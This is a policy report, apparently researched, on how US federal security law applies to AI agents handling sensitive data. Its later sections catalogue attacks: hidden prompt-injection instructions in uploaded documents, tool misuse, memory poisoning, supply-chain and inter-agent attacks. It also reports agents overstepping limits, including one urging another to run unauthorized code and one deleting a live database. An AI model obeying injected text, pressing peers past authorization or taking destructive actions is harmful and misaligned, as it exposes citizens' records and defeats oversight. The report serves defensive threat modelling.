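# Threat modelling and monitoring duties for US federal agencies that run AI agents on sensitive data

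## How federal cybersecurity duties work and where AI agents fit

AI agents are programs built on an AI model that plan steps and act through tools, such as databases, email or code, with limited human input. US federal agencies are giving them access to sensitive data, meaning information whose exposure would harm people or the government, such as tax returns, health records and benefit case files. To address the risk, an agency might have to write a threat model, which describes what an attacker could target, who the attacker might be, what route the attack would take and what harm would follow. It might also have to monitor the agent in use, which includes keeping records that show what the agent did and stepping in when something goes wrong.

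As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require agencies to do threat modelling or monitoring specifically for AI agents. However, agencies have many general security duties for every information system they run, and an agent is part of an information system.

### The chain of rules

The general duties start with FISMA, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section requires the head of each agency to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that could come from unauthorized access, disclosure, alteration or destruction. This duty covers records that a contractor holds for the agency and systems that a contractor runs on its behalf, so an agency that rents an agent from a vendor is still responsible for protecting the data.

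Each agency must also keep a documented security program. By statute, the program must include periodic risk assessments, policies based on them, plans for individual systems, staff training, a process for fixing deficiencies, and procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to incidents. The agency must test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year. It must also have an annual independent evaluation, which its inspector general performs if it has one.

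FISMA does not single out technologies. Its stated purposes, in the U.S. Code's *Information Security* (2022) subchapter, include minimum controls for federal systems, but Congress left the choice of specific security products to the agencies. The statute therefore covers an AI agent from the day an agency switches it on, with no amendment needed. It does not specify what adequate protection of an agent consists of, because that detail comes from lower-level rules and guidance.

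| Instrument | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Congress | Binding on agencies |
| OMB memoranda and circulars | Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House | Binding on executive agencies |
| Binding operational directives (BODs) and emergency directives | Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Binding on civilian executive agencies |
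| Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) | Secretary of Commerce, from drafts by NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Binding, except for national security systems |
| NIST Special Publications | NIST | Guidelines, which become binding where a FIPS or OMB policy tells agencies to use them |
| Overlays, profiles, joint guidance, alerts | NIST, CISA and partner bodies | Voluntary, unless a binding rule adopts them |

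OMB can overrule CISA, which is part of DHS, on agency information security. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* section, OMB's Director oversees agency information security and can revise or repeal a DHS directive that conflicts with OMB policy. CISA could order civilian agencies to monitor their AI agents in a particular way, but the order would have to fit OMB's AI policy, whose main memorandum is M-25-21, "Accelerating Federal Use of AI".

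BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on June 10, is a recent example of a compulsory order. It requires agencies to fix high-risk software vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. The law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive does not apply to contractors, though CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that support or run their systems. Most federal security duties reach a vendor this way, because the agency owes the duty and has to pass it on by contract.

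Federal agencies must choose their security controls from NIST's central catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The catalogue is formally a guideline, but FIPS 200, a binding standard, directs agencies to use it. Nearly everything NIST has published on AI is voluntary, and private companies can treat all of NIST's work as voluntary.

Agencies may not follow even a binding rule. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) distinguishes the policy that OMB sets from the compliance processes that each agency builds. It cites a 2023 study of earlier federal AI mandates, in which researchers could verify the completion of fewer than 40 percent of the required actions. Some of the shortfall may be poor record-keeping, but the same offices would have to carry out any new duty covering AI agents.

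### Systems outside the chain

Most of these requirements do not apply to national security systems. FISMA defines such systems as those that are used for intelligence, codebreaking and related work, or the command of military forces or weapons, that are critical to military or intelligence missions, or that hold classified information. The definition excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll, even at the Pentagon.

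Agencies that operate national security systems follow standards issued as the President directs, mainly through the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. Under the U.S. Code's *National security systems* section, the head of each agency that operates such a system is responsible for protecting it. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile describes NIST's remit as covering "other than national security-related information". FISMA also has separate rules for Defense and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the mission. For these systems, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence exercise powers that OMB and DHS hold elsewhere, and CISA's directives do not apply.

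Part of the reason for the split is secrecy. A list of weaknesses in a weapons network would be valuable to an attacker, so few outsiders should see it. The rest of the reason is historical. In 1984 a presidential directive gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in protecting sensitive but unclassified civilian data. Congress objected to a spy agency setting rules for civilian computers, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave that job to the agency that became NIST.

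AI policy has followed the same division. Executive Order 14409 was signed on June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs the Committee on National Security Systems, Homeland Security and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to prioritize AI-enabled cyber defense, according to an unreviewed machine summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) entry. A separate memorandum that month told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. A monitoring duty built on FISMA, OMB memoranda and CISA directives would mostly cover civilian agencies and their unclassified systems, but those systems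 hold the tax, health and benefits records of most of the population.

### How a system gets permission to run

Before a federal system may run, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate (ATO), accepting the system's risk. OMB Circular A-130 requires this authorization, and NIST's Risk Management Framework describes the steps for obtaining it. As a hypothetical example, a benefits agency might want an agent to read disability claims, draft letters to claimants and update their records.

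Staff begin by rating the system under FIPS 199, a binding standard from 2004. They list the kinds of information it handles and ask, for each kind, how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong person sees it), integrity (someone wrongly alters it) or availability (nobody can get at it). The rating is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one and high for a severe or catastrophic one. For the claims system the result might be:

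(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)

For each security objective, a system takes the highest rating of any kind of information it handles. FIPS 200 then sets the whole system's impact level to the highest of those three ratings, which is moderate in this example. An agent is useful because of its connections, but each new connection can raise the impact level. If the agency later lets the agent write to a payment file whose integrity it rates high, the entire system becomes high-impact.

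The impact level determines the control baseline, the set of controls from the 800-53 catalogue that the system must start with. At every level the agency has to limit access, log events, manage changes and assess risk. Higher baselines add controls and stricter versions of existing ones. Staff then tailor the baseline. They can leave out a control if they justify it, replace it with a comparable safeguard, or apply an overlay, a published adjustment for one kind of technology.

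The security plan records how each control works in this particular system. It also draws the authorization boundary, which marks everything the official's signature will cover. In drawing it, the agency has to choose whether to treat an agent as a new system with its own ATO or as a change to the claims system, which already has one. Treating it as a change is quicker, but can leave the agent running on a permission that an official granted before anyone had thought of using agents, unless someone judges the change significant enough to send back for review. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, FedRAMP, the government's shared vetting program, can supply evidence about the vendor's service, but the agency still has to authorize its own use.

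Assessors then examine the documents, interview staff and test the controls. At the moderate and high levels, they must be independent of the people who built or run the system. Unfixed weaknesses go into a plan of action with dates for fixing them. The authorizing official reads the package, weighs the residual risk (what remains after the controls are applied) and signs, signs with conditions, or refuses. The signature records who accepted the risk, which matters if something later goes wrong.

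Staff then begin continuous monitoring, in which they recheck controls on a schedule, scan for known vulnerabilities, review logs and track configuration changes. If the system changes significantly, it goes back to the authorizing official. This process suits software that keeps behaving as it did in testing until someone changes it.

### Why an agent is a different kind of software

The programmer of a conventional claims system specifies in advance how the program handles each field of a form. The program stores whatever a claimant types in the remarks box and prints it on request. Unless the code has a flaw, nothing typed there can make the program email the file to a stranger.

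A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its answers vary between attempts, and some are wrong. In the simple case, though, a person receives the answers and decides what to do about them.

An agent uses the same kind of model in a loop. A surrounding program combines the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of the available tools into one text, which the model continues. If the continuation is a tool call, such as a database query, the program runs it with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The law firm Reed Smith, summarizing guidance from CISA, the NSA and allied agencies, says each agent has its own language model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside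 data sources, memory and outputs. Agents can take actions such as editing files and filling in forms.

The weakness comes from that single running text. The employee's request and a paragraph from a claimant's letter may be labelled differently, but the model continues from both, so either can affect what it produces next. Suppose a letter contains a line, in white type on a white page, telling the reader to look up everyone else at the same address and send their files to an outside mailbox. A clerk who noticed the line would be alarmed, but an agent may simply follow it. This is called prompt injection, or agent hijacking. Developers train models to give their standing instructions priority over anything in a retrieved document, which makes these attacks less likely to work but doesn't reliably prevent them.

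Database engineers faced a related problem years ago, when attackers typed commands into web forms and poorly written programs executed them. Engineers fixed this by sending commands and data through separate channels. That fix does not work as well for language models, because they are useful for acting on what they read in ordinary language.

During an attack like the one in the letter, every conventional control could be working as configured. The agent's account is valid, it has permission to run the query, the mail server handles the message normally, and a vulnerability scan would find nothing. The agent's behavior can also change when the vendor updates the model or a new kind of document starts arriving in the inbox, even if no one at the agency has changed the configuration. An assessment made before launch is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a payroll program,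 so the agency depends more on working out the routes of attack beforehand and monitoring the agent afterwards.

### The legal position in December 2026

In early July 2026, the latest entry on the White House list of OMB memoranda was M-26-15, dated June 24, and no title on the list was about AI agents. Several of the memoranda still bind agencies that use agents. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, whether or not the system is an agent, and M-26-14 governs agency logging in general.

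OMB appears to have issued no agent-specific memorandum since July, and CISA no agent-specific directive. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that on October 20 NIST, CISA and the NSA set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents. CISA's November 30 alert about attackers who use agents, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports numerous incidents, some at federal civilian agencies. It urges organizations to patch, restrict privileges and reduce what they expose to the internet, but places no duty on agencies regarding the agents they run. It refers readers to BOD 26-04, an order about software updates, for a method of setting patching priorities.

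Earlier agent-specific material is voluntary too. On May 1, CISA (2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the guidance that Reed Smith summarizes. Slides from a NIST (2026) workshop describe tests for agent hijacking that NIST's AI center is developing, and attack exercises that the center runs on American agent products with the companies' consent. NIST's planned overlays for agents would come closest to the binding control catalogue, but on October 20 the project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. Its only annotated outline covered predictive AI.

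The odd phrase in that title comes from an executive order of September 29, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Newer federal documents therefore call AI agents "SI agents". Existing legal definitions are unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, so the new term does not change anyone's duties.

The duty to model threats to AI agents and monitor them in use therefore comes from several sources, only some of which are binding. Agencies must assess risk, test controls and respond to incidents, but these obligations are general. Advice written specifically for agents is voluntary, and the overlays that might connect the two are only proposed. An agency that gave an AI agent access to tax records without assessing the risk at all would breach FISMA. If it assessed the risk by its usual method but never considered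 what a hostile document might make the agent do, its security plan would be weak, but it could still argue that it had followed the rules.

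## Which deployments would be covered

A rule written specifically for AI agents would have to define which ones it covered. Covering every program that contains a language model would require agencies to write threat models even for grammar checkers. A rule limited to AI that decides people's cases would miss agents that can read millions of records without deciding any cases.

As an example, a fictional benefits agency runs a casework agent. Applicants upload pay slips, bank statements and doctors' letters. When a caseworker opens a case, the agent reads the uploads, looks up the applicant in a database of two million people, and writes a summary with a list of any missing documents. It can also email the applicant to request them. It can't change a record or approve a payment, and a caseworker decides every claim. The agent runs on a vendor's model and queries the database through a service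 account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. That account can read every record because caseworkers take cases from all over the country.

### What counts as sensitive data

No single federal rule defines sensitive data. Agencies work with several overlapping definitions, all of them in binding rules.

| Kind of data | Defining rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Personally identifiable information (PII) | OMB Circular A-130 | Anything that can identify a person, alone or in combination with other information |
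| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | 32 CFR part 2002, under Executive Order 13556 | Unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect |
| Tax records | Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code | Tax returns, and nearly everything the IRS collects or creates about a person's tax liability |
| Health records | 45 CFR 160.103, under the health privacy law HIPAA | Identifiable health information held by health plans, most care providers and their contractors |
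| High value assets | OMB memorandum M-19-03 | Information or systems that an agency designates as critical, because their loss or corruption would do serious harm |

PII is the broadest of these, since it includes both staff phone lists and psychiatric reports. A duty that applied to any PII would cover almost every agent, because any agent that reads email processes names. CUI is a more useful threshold. The National Archives keeps a public list of its categories, which include many kinds of personal, tax and health information, and agencies must protect even ordinary CUI at the moderate confidentiality level or higher.

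The tax and health definitions depend on where a record came from and who holds it. Section 6103 does not protect the copy of a tax return that an applicant uploads to a benefits agency. If the agency gets the same income figure from the IRS, section 6103 does protect it, and an employee who leaks it can go to prison. If the agency copies that figure into its summary, the summary becomes protected tax information too. HIPAA covers a doctor's letter at the hospital but generally not in a benefits agency's file, unless the agency is itself a health plan or provider. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers both the tax return and the letter once the agency files them in a system that it searches by name or identifying number.

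A workable threshold, which would be a new proposal, is to always treat CUI, tax records, health records and anything in a high value asset as sensitive. Other PII would count when the agency rates the harm from its exposure as moderate or high under FIPS 199, a rating it must make anyway. Staff would have to rate the data the agent can reach as a whole rather than record by record, since a list of two million home addresses is worth far more to a thief than a single address.

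### What counts as an agent deployment

An agent deployment is an agent together with its model, instructions, tools, credentials, memory and data connections, as the agency runs it for one purpose. The model alone is the wrong unit because deployments of the same model can carry very different risks. For example, the benefits agency might also give its staff a plain chat window that uses the same vendor model as its casework agent. Connecting that window to the database would create a new deployment, even with the model unchanged.

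Existing policy has no ready-made definition of an AI agent. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers AI whether or not it is autonomous and does not define agents separately. A scope test could instead set three conditions and cover only deployments that meet all of them.

The first condition is that the model can use tools, meaning its output can trigger a database query, file edit, email or other action outside the model. Reading data counts as an action, even though it doesn't change the database, because it brings records into the agent's context and a later step can send them elsewhere. A chat window with no tools would not be covered, though ordinary security and privacy rules would still apply to what staff paste into it.

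To be covered, an agent must also have access to sensitive data, either through its credentials or in the material people give it. Its access includes everything its account can open, regardless of its instructions. The casework agent's instructions tell it to look up only the current applicant, but its account can read two million records, and an attacker who took control of the agent would have all of the account's access. Access through a login borrowed from an employee also counts.

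The last condition is freedom to act, meaning that the model chooses at least some steps and the surrounding program carries them out before a person has seen them. A script that always runs the same query and then has a model summarize the result would not qualify. M-25-21 similarly excludes software that follows only human-written rules. A deployment in which a person reads and approves every call would also be exempt, which would tempt agencies to add an "approve" button and change nothing else. To claim this exemption, an agency should have to show that its reviewers have time to read the calls and do sometimes refuse them.

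The test does not depend on whether the agent reads material from outsiders, even though prompt injection arrives through such material. Staff can connect a new inbox in an afternoon, and an agent should not move in and out of scope each time they add or remove one. The threat model is a better place to record these connections.

### High-impact AI under M-25-21

OMB memorandum M-25-21 is a natural candidate for setting the scope of these duties because it already sorts federal AI by risk and binds executive agencies. OMB issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. It does not apply to AI in national security systems, and its risk practices do not bind intelligence agencies.

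Under the memo, AI is high-impact when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to jobs, housing, credit and similar programs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets, including information that the government has marked as sensitive. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

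The memo also lists fifteen categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, traffic control, hiring and decisions on federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of each such determination.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

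- test it before deployment, in ways that reflect real conditions
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the official accepting the risk signs
- monitor it for harm to its performance and security, and for effects on privacy and civil rights
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, and a fail-safe where practicable
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
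- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate

The memo's monitoring practice comes closest to a duty to watch an agent in use. It requires testing and periodic human review "where feasible", and the monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the AI after deployment. It does not specify which events to log or how quickly anyone must respond. None of the seven practices requires a threat model.

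The practices took full effect on April 3, 2026, and an agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless it has a waiver or is an exempt pilot. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular application after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. Pilots can be exempt, although an agent in a pilot can still hold credentials to a live database. To qualify, a pilot must be small and short, the chief AI officer must certify it, people must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must follow the practices where practicable.

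The memo also requires most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts about 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, of which 445, or 12.3 percent, are high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs applied the high-impact label to 215 of its 367 uses, and the Department of Health and Human Services to 2 of its 447, according to the unofficial count in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Their missions differ, but probably not enough to explain that gap. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general said that the agency needed to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

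Agencies have also disclosed little about their safeguards. AI Analytics found that they reported established monitoring for 40 of the 445 high-impact uses and monitoring in progress for 87, and gave no answer for 318. Many of those blanks may be legitimate, since OMB required answers only for fully deployed uses. However, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk.

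An agency could not identify its AI agents from its own inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists fields for the type of AI, whether the use involves personally identifiable information and whether it has an authorization to operate, but none for the tools the AI can call, the credentials it holds or the actions it can take without approval. According to *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, the description of each use is typically a single sentence.

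### Why high-impact AI and sensitive data diverge

The high-impact test depends on how an agency uses the AI's output, while a test for sensitive data depends on what data the AI can access. Software that times traffic signals is high-impact if its output controls the lights, though it may never process personal data. An agent that sorts mail at a tax office could read thousands of returns a day without its output being the basis for a decision about anyone.

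The casework agent may or may not count as high-impact. Benefits decisions are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the agency would have to treat the agent that way unless it showed that the agent's summaries were not a principal basis for deciding claims. If caseworkers read the uploaded documents themselves and gave their own reasons, the agency could probably show this, and the seven practices would no longer apply, even though the agent's service account could still read two million records.

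OMB wrote the memo with decisions in mind. Its account of AI risk includes attacks that make a system misclassify something, but leaves out the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that agencies feed into a model. A forged letter that made the casework agent report a false income would be an AI risk under the memo. If the letter made the agent email out other applicants' files, the harm would mostly fall under general security and privacy rules. Those rules have gaps too. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, assessed OMB's AI guidance against ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and concluded that the guidance did not fully address eight of them.

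In hiring, an AI use can involve a great deal of personal data and still fall outside the high-impact class. On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies on how to apply M-25-21 to recruitment. Hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) concludes that several common uses are generally not. These include screening résumés and summarizing candidates, as long as an official reviews the full application and bases the decision on it. OPM takes the same view of AI that scores and ranks candidates, if each score can be traced to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

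OPM's memo is advice. It says that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict, and that agencies remain responsible for their own determinations. But under the memo, a use is high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step" if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the underlying record.

OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, defended the memo as a correction for "overly cautious" agencies. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to hire a federal employee at 87 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant screening. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries said that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. Other agencies had already used the same reasoning.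 Brookings matched entries across two years of inventories and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would still miss the mailroom agent because it would cover only AI involved in decisions.

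Hiring files can include military records, proof of disability and citizenship documents. OPM says agencies must process them only in authorized tools with the usual Privacy Act protections, whether or not the use is high-impact. It does not discuss what an agent might do with the files if someone attacked it, although any applicant could try by hiding instructions in a résumé. An official who reads the full application may notice that such instructions have distorted the AI's summary, but that review won't stop the agent from sending out other candidates' files while it works.

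The high-impact label also depends on people's working habits, which can change while the software stays the same. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If a hiring office lost half its reviewers and the rest began approving summaries unread, its screening tool would become high-impact under OPM's test, and perhaps nobody would update the paperwork. Checking what an agent's account can open is easier than checking how people work.

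### Four borderline deployments

Suppose a developer at the benefits agency uses a coding assistant that can run commands, and a configuration file on the developer's machine contains the password to the live database. OMB lets agencies report all AI code generation as one inventory entry, so this assistant would look the same there as one that only completes lines of text. It is unlikely to be high-impact, because nobody decides a claim based on its code. The three-part test would cover it, because it can find and use the password. If the developer removed the password and switched to a test database of invented people, the test would no longer cover the assistant. This is a good feature of the test, because the easiest way to avoid the duty is to remove the access that makes the assistant dangerous.

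A second case is a vendor update that adds an agent to software the agency already owns, such as an assistant in the case-management system that can search files and send messages. OMB's documents are not entirely consistent about features like this. The definition of an "AI system" in M-25-21 leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, while the OMB inventory instructions require agencies to count embedded AI, individually or in a collective entry. A duty for agents should apply from the moment the feature can act on sensitive data, regardless of how the agency acquired it. To make that workable, the agency would need to keep new agent features off until someone had reviewed them, and might need contract terms requiring vendors to announce them.

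Contractors run many federal AI systems. Brookings found that they were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed uses whose inventory entries record how they were developed. If the benefits agency hired a company to run the casework agent, the agent would clearly be in scope, because FISMA and M-25-21 both cover what a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. The case is less clear when a call-center contractor's staff use the company's own agent to summarize calls from applicants. The agency never asked for an agent, but the calls contain its applicants' information, which FISMA protects even when a contractor holds it. The duty should therefore cover that agent, but not the one the company uses for its own payroll.

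The hardest case is an agent that the agency doesn't know about. For example, a caseworker might install a browser agent at work and let it use the case system under the caseworker's own login. The agent has tools, access to sensitive data and freedom to act, so it meets all three conditions. But it has no ATO or inventory entry, and its activity in the case system may look like an employee working unusually fast. The agency can't write a threat model for a deployment it doesn't know about, so it would instead have to ban unapproved agents on sensitive systems, look for them, and treat each one it found as a security incident until it had removed or authorized the agent. M-25-21 says only that agencies "should" have a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI. A ban is also more likely to hold if staff can get an approved agent reasonably quickly, because otherwise some will keep using their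 own and hide it better.

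## Agent attack categories and how often attacks succeed

Once an agency decides that a deployment is covered, it needs a list of ways the deployment could go wrong. Most of the problems researchers have documented fall into seven categories: prompt injection, tool misuse, stolen or excessive privileges, poisoned memory or data, compromised suppliers, attacks that spread between agents, and harmful actions with no attacker. No binding federal rule requires agencies to use this list or any other.

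One attack can involve several of these categories. For example, a forged pay slip might hijack the benefits agency's casework agent, which would then misuse its email tool and its wide access to the database.

### The seven categories

Prompt injection is easy to attempt. At the benefits agency, any applicant who uploads a bank statement could try it. The attack might make the agent leak other people's files or leave a damaging fact out of a summary. One documented case is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It showed that an attacker could extract data without the victim clicking on anything, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode.

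In tool misuse, an agent uses a permitted tool in a way its owners never intended. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM team's attack on a commercial assistant that fixes bugs in software projects. Its developers had limited it to a short list of supposedly harmless commands, but some of those commands had obscure features that could start other programs. The testers hid instructions in a bug report that made the assistant use these features to run whatever they chose. The casework agent has no command line, but the email tool it uses to request missing pay slips could also send out a stranger's medical letters.

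How much an attacker gains depends on the agent's privileges. The IBM team found that the computer running the bug-fixing assistant could also open cloud storage with copies of other projects' code, access the task didn't require. An agent can have too much access from the start or accumulate it over time, and an attacker can also steal its password or key. The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and four other agencies give a hypothetical example in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, their guidance from May. A purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. Security engineers call an agent misused this way a "confused deputy". The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent using its own account.

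Memory and data poisoning works more slowly. Some agents keep notes between sessions or search a library of documents before answering, and an attacker can plant a false entry in either one and wait for the agent to find it. For example, a false note that an outside address belongs to an auditor could lead an agent to send files there for weeks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini whose effects appeared long after the first contact. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classes ordinary prompt injection as lasting for a session and memory poisoning as lasting in the memory. Restarting the agent may therefore end a prompt injection but leave poisoned memory in place.

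Agencies buy most of their models and tools, so an attacker can also start with a supplier. A compromised component can reach whatever data the agent passes to it, and every customer that installs it is exposed. In 2025 someone planted destructive instructions in Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Cycode puts its installs at more than 950,000. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool with a name similar to a trusted tool's and write a persuasive description for it. The six-agency guidance warns that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

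When agents hand work to each other, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a bad instruction can spread. An agent without access to tax records might persuade an agent with access to fetch them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) documents a similar case among the company's own models during a security test in July 2026. One agent hesitated to run code on another company's system because it doubted that this was authorized. A second agent posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

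In the last category, an agent does harm while pursuing its assigned task, with no attacker involved. It may have misunderstood the task or found a shortcut. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. A benefits agency could lose records the same way, or expose them if an agent copied files somewhere convenient but insecure.

### Where the published lists disagree

An agency can use existing lists of attack categories. The six-agency guidance recommends threat modelling with up-to-date lists of agent risks, and gives two examples. One comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks. The other is ATLAS, a catalog run by MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the US government. Both the lists and the recommendation to use them are voluntary.

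NIST's voluntary taxonomy, AI 100-2, covers attacks on machine learning in general. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists the taxonomy's four main classes as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that causes the model to make an error. Poisoning corrupts the training data, privacy attacks extract information about that data or the model, and abuse repurposes the system in ways its owner didn't intend. The 2025 edition also discusses indirect prompt injection and agents. But the four classes fit an agency's threat model poorly, because they describe attacks on an AI model and much of an agent's risk comes from its tools and credentials.

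OWASP's list has ten entries, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a real incident to most of them. ATLAS is much longer because it breaks attacks into steps. In November 2025 it had 84 techniques by Vectra AI's count, grouped under 16 tactics, or attacker's aims. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) shows that the October release added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, taking credentials from its configuration and sending data out through its tools. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by April 2026. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so an agency that cited it would need to record the version it used.

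The six agencies sort risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structural, and accountability. The table approximately matches the seven categories to the nearest entries in the three lists that deal most directly with agents.

| Category | OWASP list | Six-agency guidance | Example from MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Behavior | LLM prompt injection |
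| Tool misuse | Tool misuse; unexpected code execution | Structural | AI agent tool invocation |
| Stolen or excessive privilege | Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege; design and configuration | Credentials from AI agent configuration |
| Poisoned memory or data | Memory and context poisoning | Behavior | AI agent context poisoning |
| Compromised suppliers | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Design and configuration; structural | AI supply chain compromise |
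| Spread between agents | Insecure inter-agent communication; cascading failures | Structural; privilege | LLM prompt self-replication |
| No attacker | Rogue agents (in part) | Behavior | None, as ATLAS catalogs attackers' methods |

The most confusing disagreement is over the term "rogue agent". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's list uses it for both compromised agents and misaligned ones, which pursue something their users didn't want. The six agencies use it for a compromised agent that misleads its peers, and cover misalignment under behavior. If an agency wrote that it had assessed the risk of rogue agents, a reader couldn't tell which meaning it intended. The difference also affects the response, because staff have to find the hostile document or stolen key after an attack, but have to examine the task, the permissions and the model if there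 was no attacker.

The lists also differ on whether to classify an incident by its cause or its effect. OWASP puts the Amazon Q case under tool misuse because the agent's legitimate tools would have done the damage. The case fits equally well under compromised suppliers, since the attacker got in by tampering with the product. An agency that counted incidents by category would need a rule for such cases, and the simplest would be to record both the attacker's way in and the harm.

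Two of the published entries fit none of the seven categories. OWASP lists exploitation of people's trust in agents, where a confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. The six agencies list accountability, the risk that nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an error. Both are better treated as weaknesses that can make any of the seven worse, because they undermine human approval and later investigation.

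Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to sorting attacks by type, because two attacks can both count as "adversarial inputs" even though engineers would have to stop one in the model and the other in the memory store. Chu instead sorts attacks by the part of the system they target and by how long they take to appear. The objection is fair, and an agency could address it by naming the vulnerable component next to each category.

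The six agencies, including CISA, also advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out the casework agent. This advice isn't binding, and OMB's binding AI memorandum encourages agencies to adopt AI faster. An agency that gives agents access to sensitive data therefore goes against the advice but doesn't break any rule.

### How often prompt injection works

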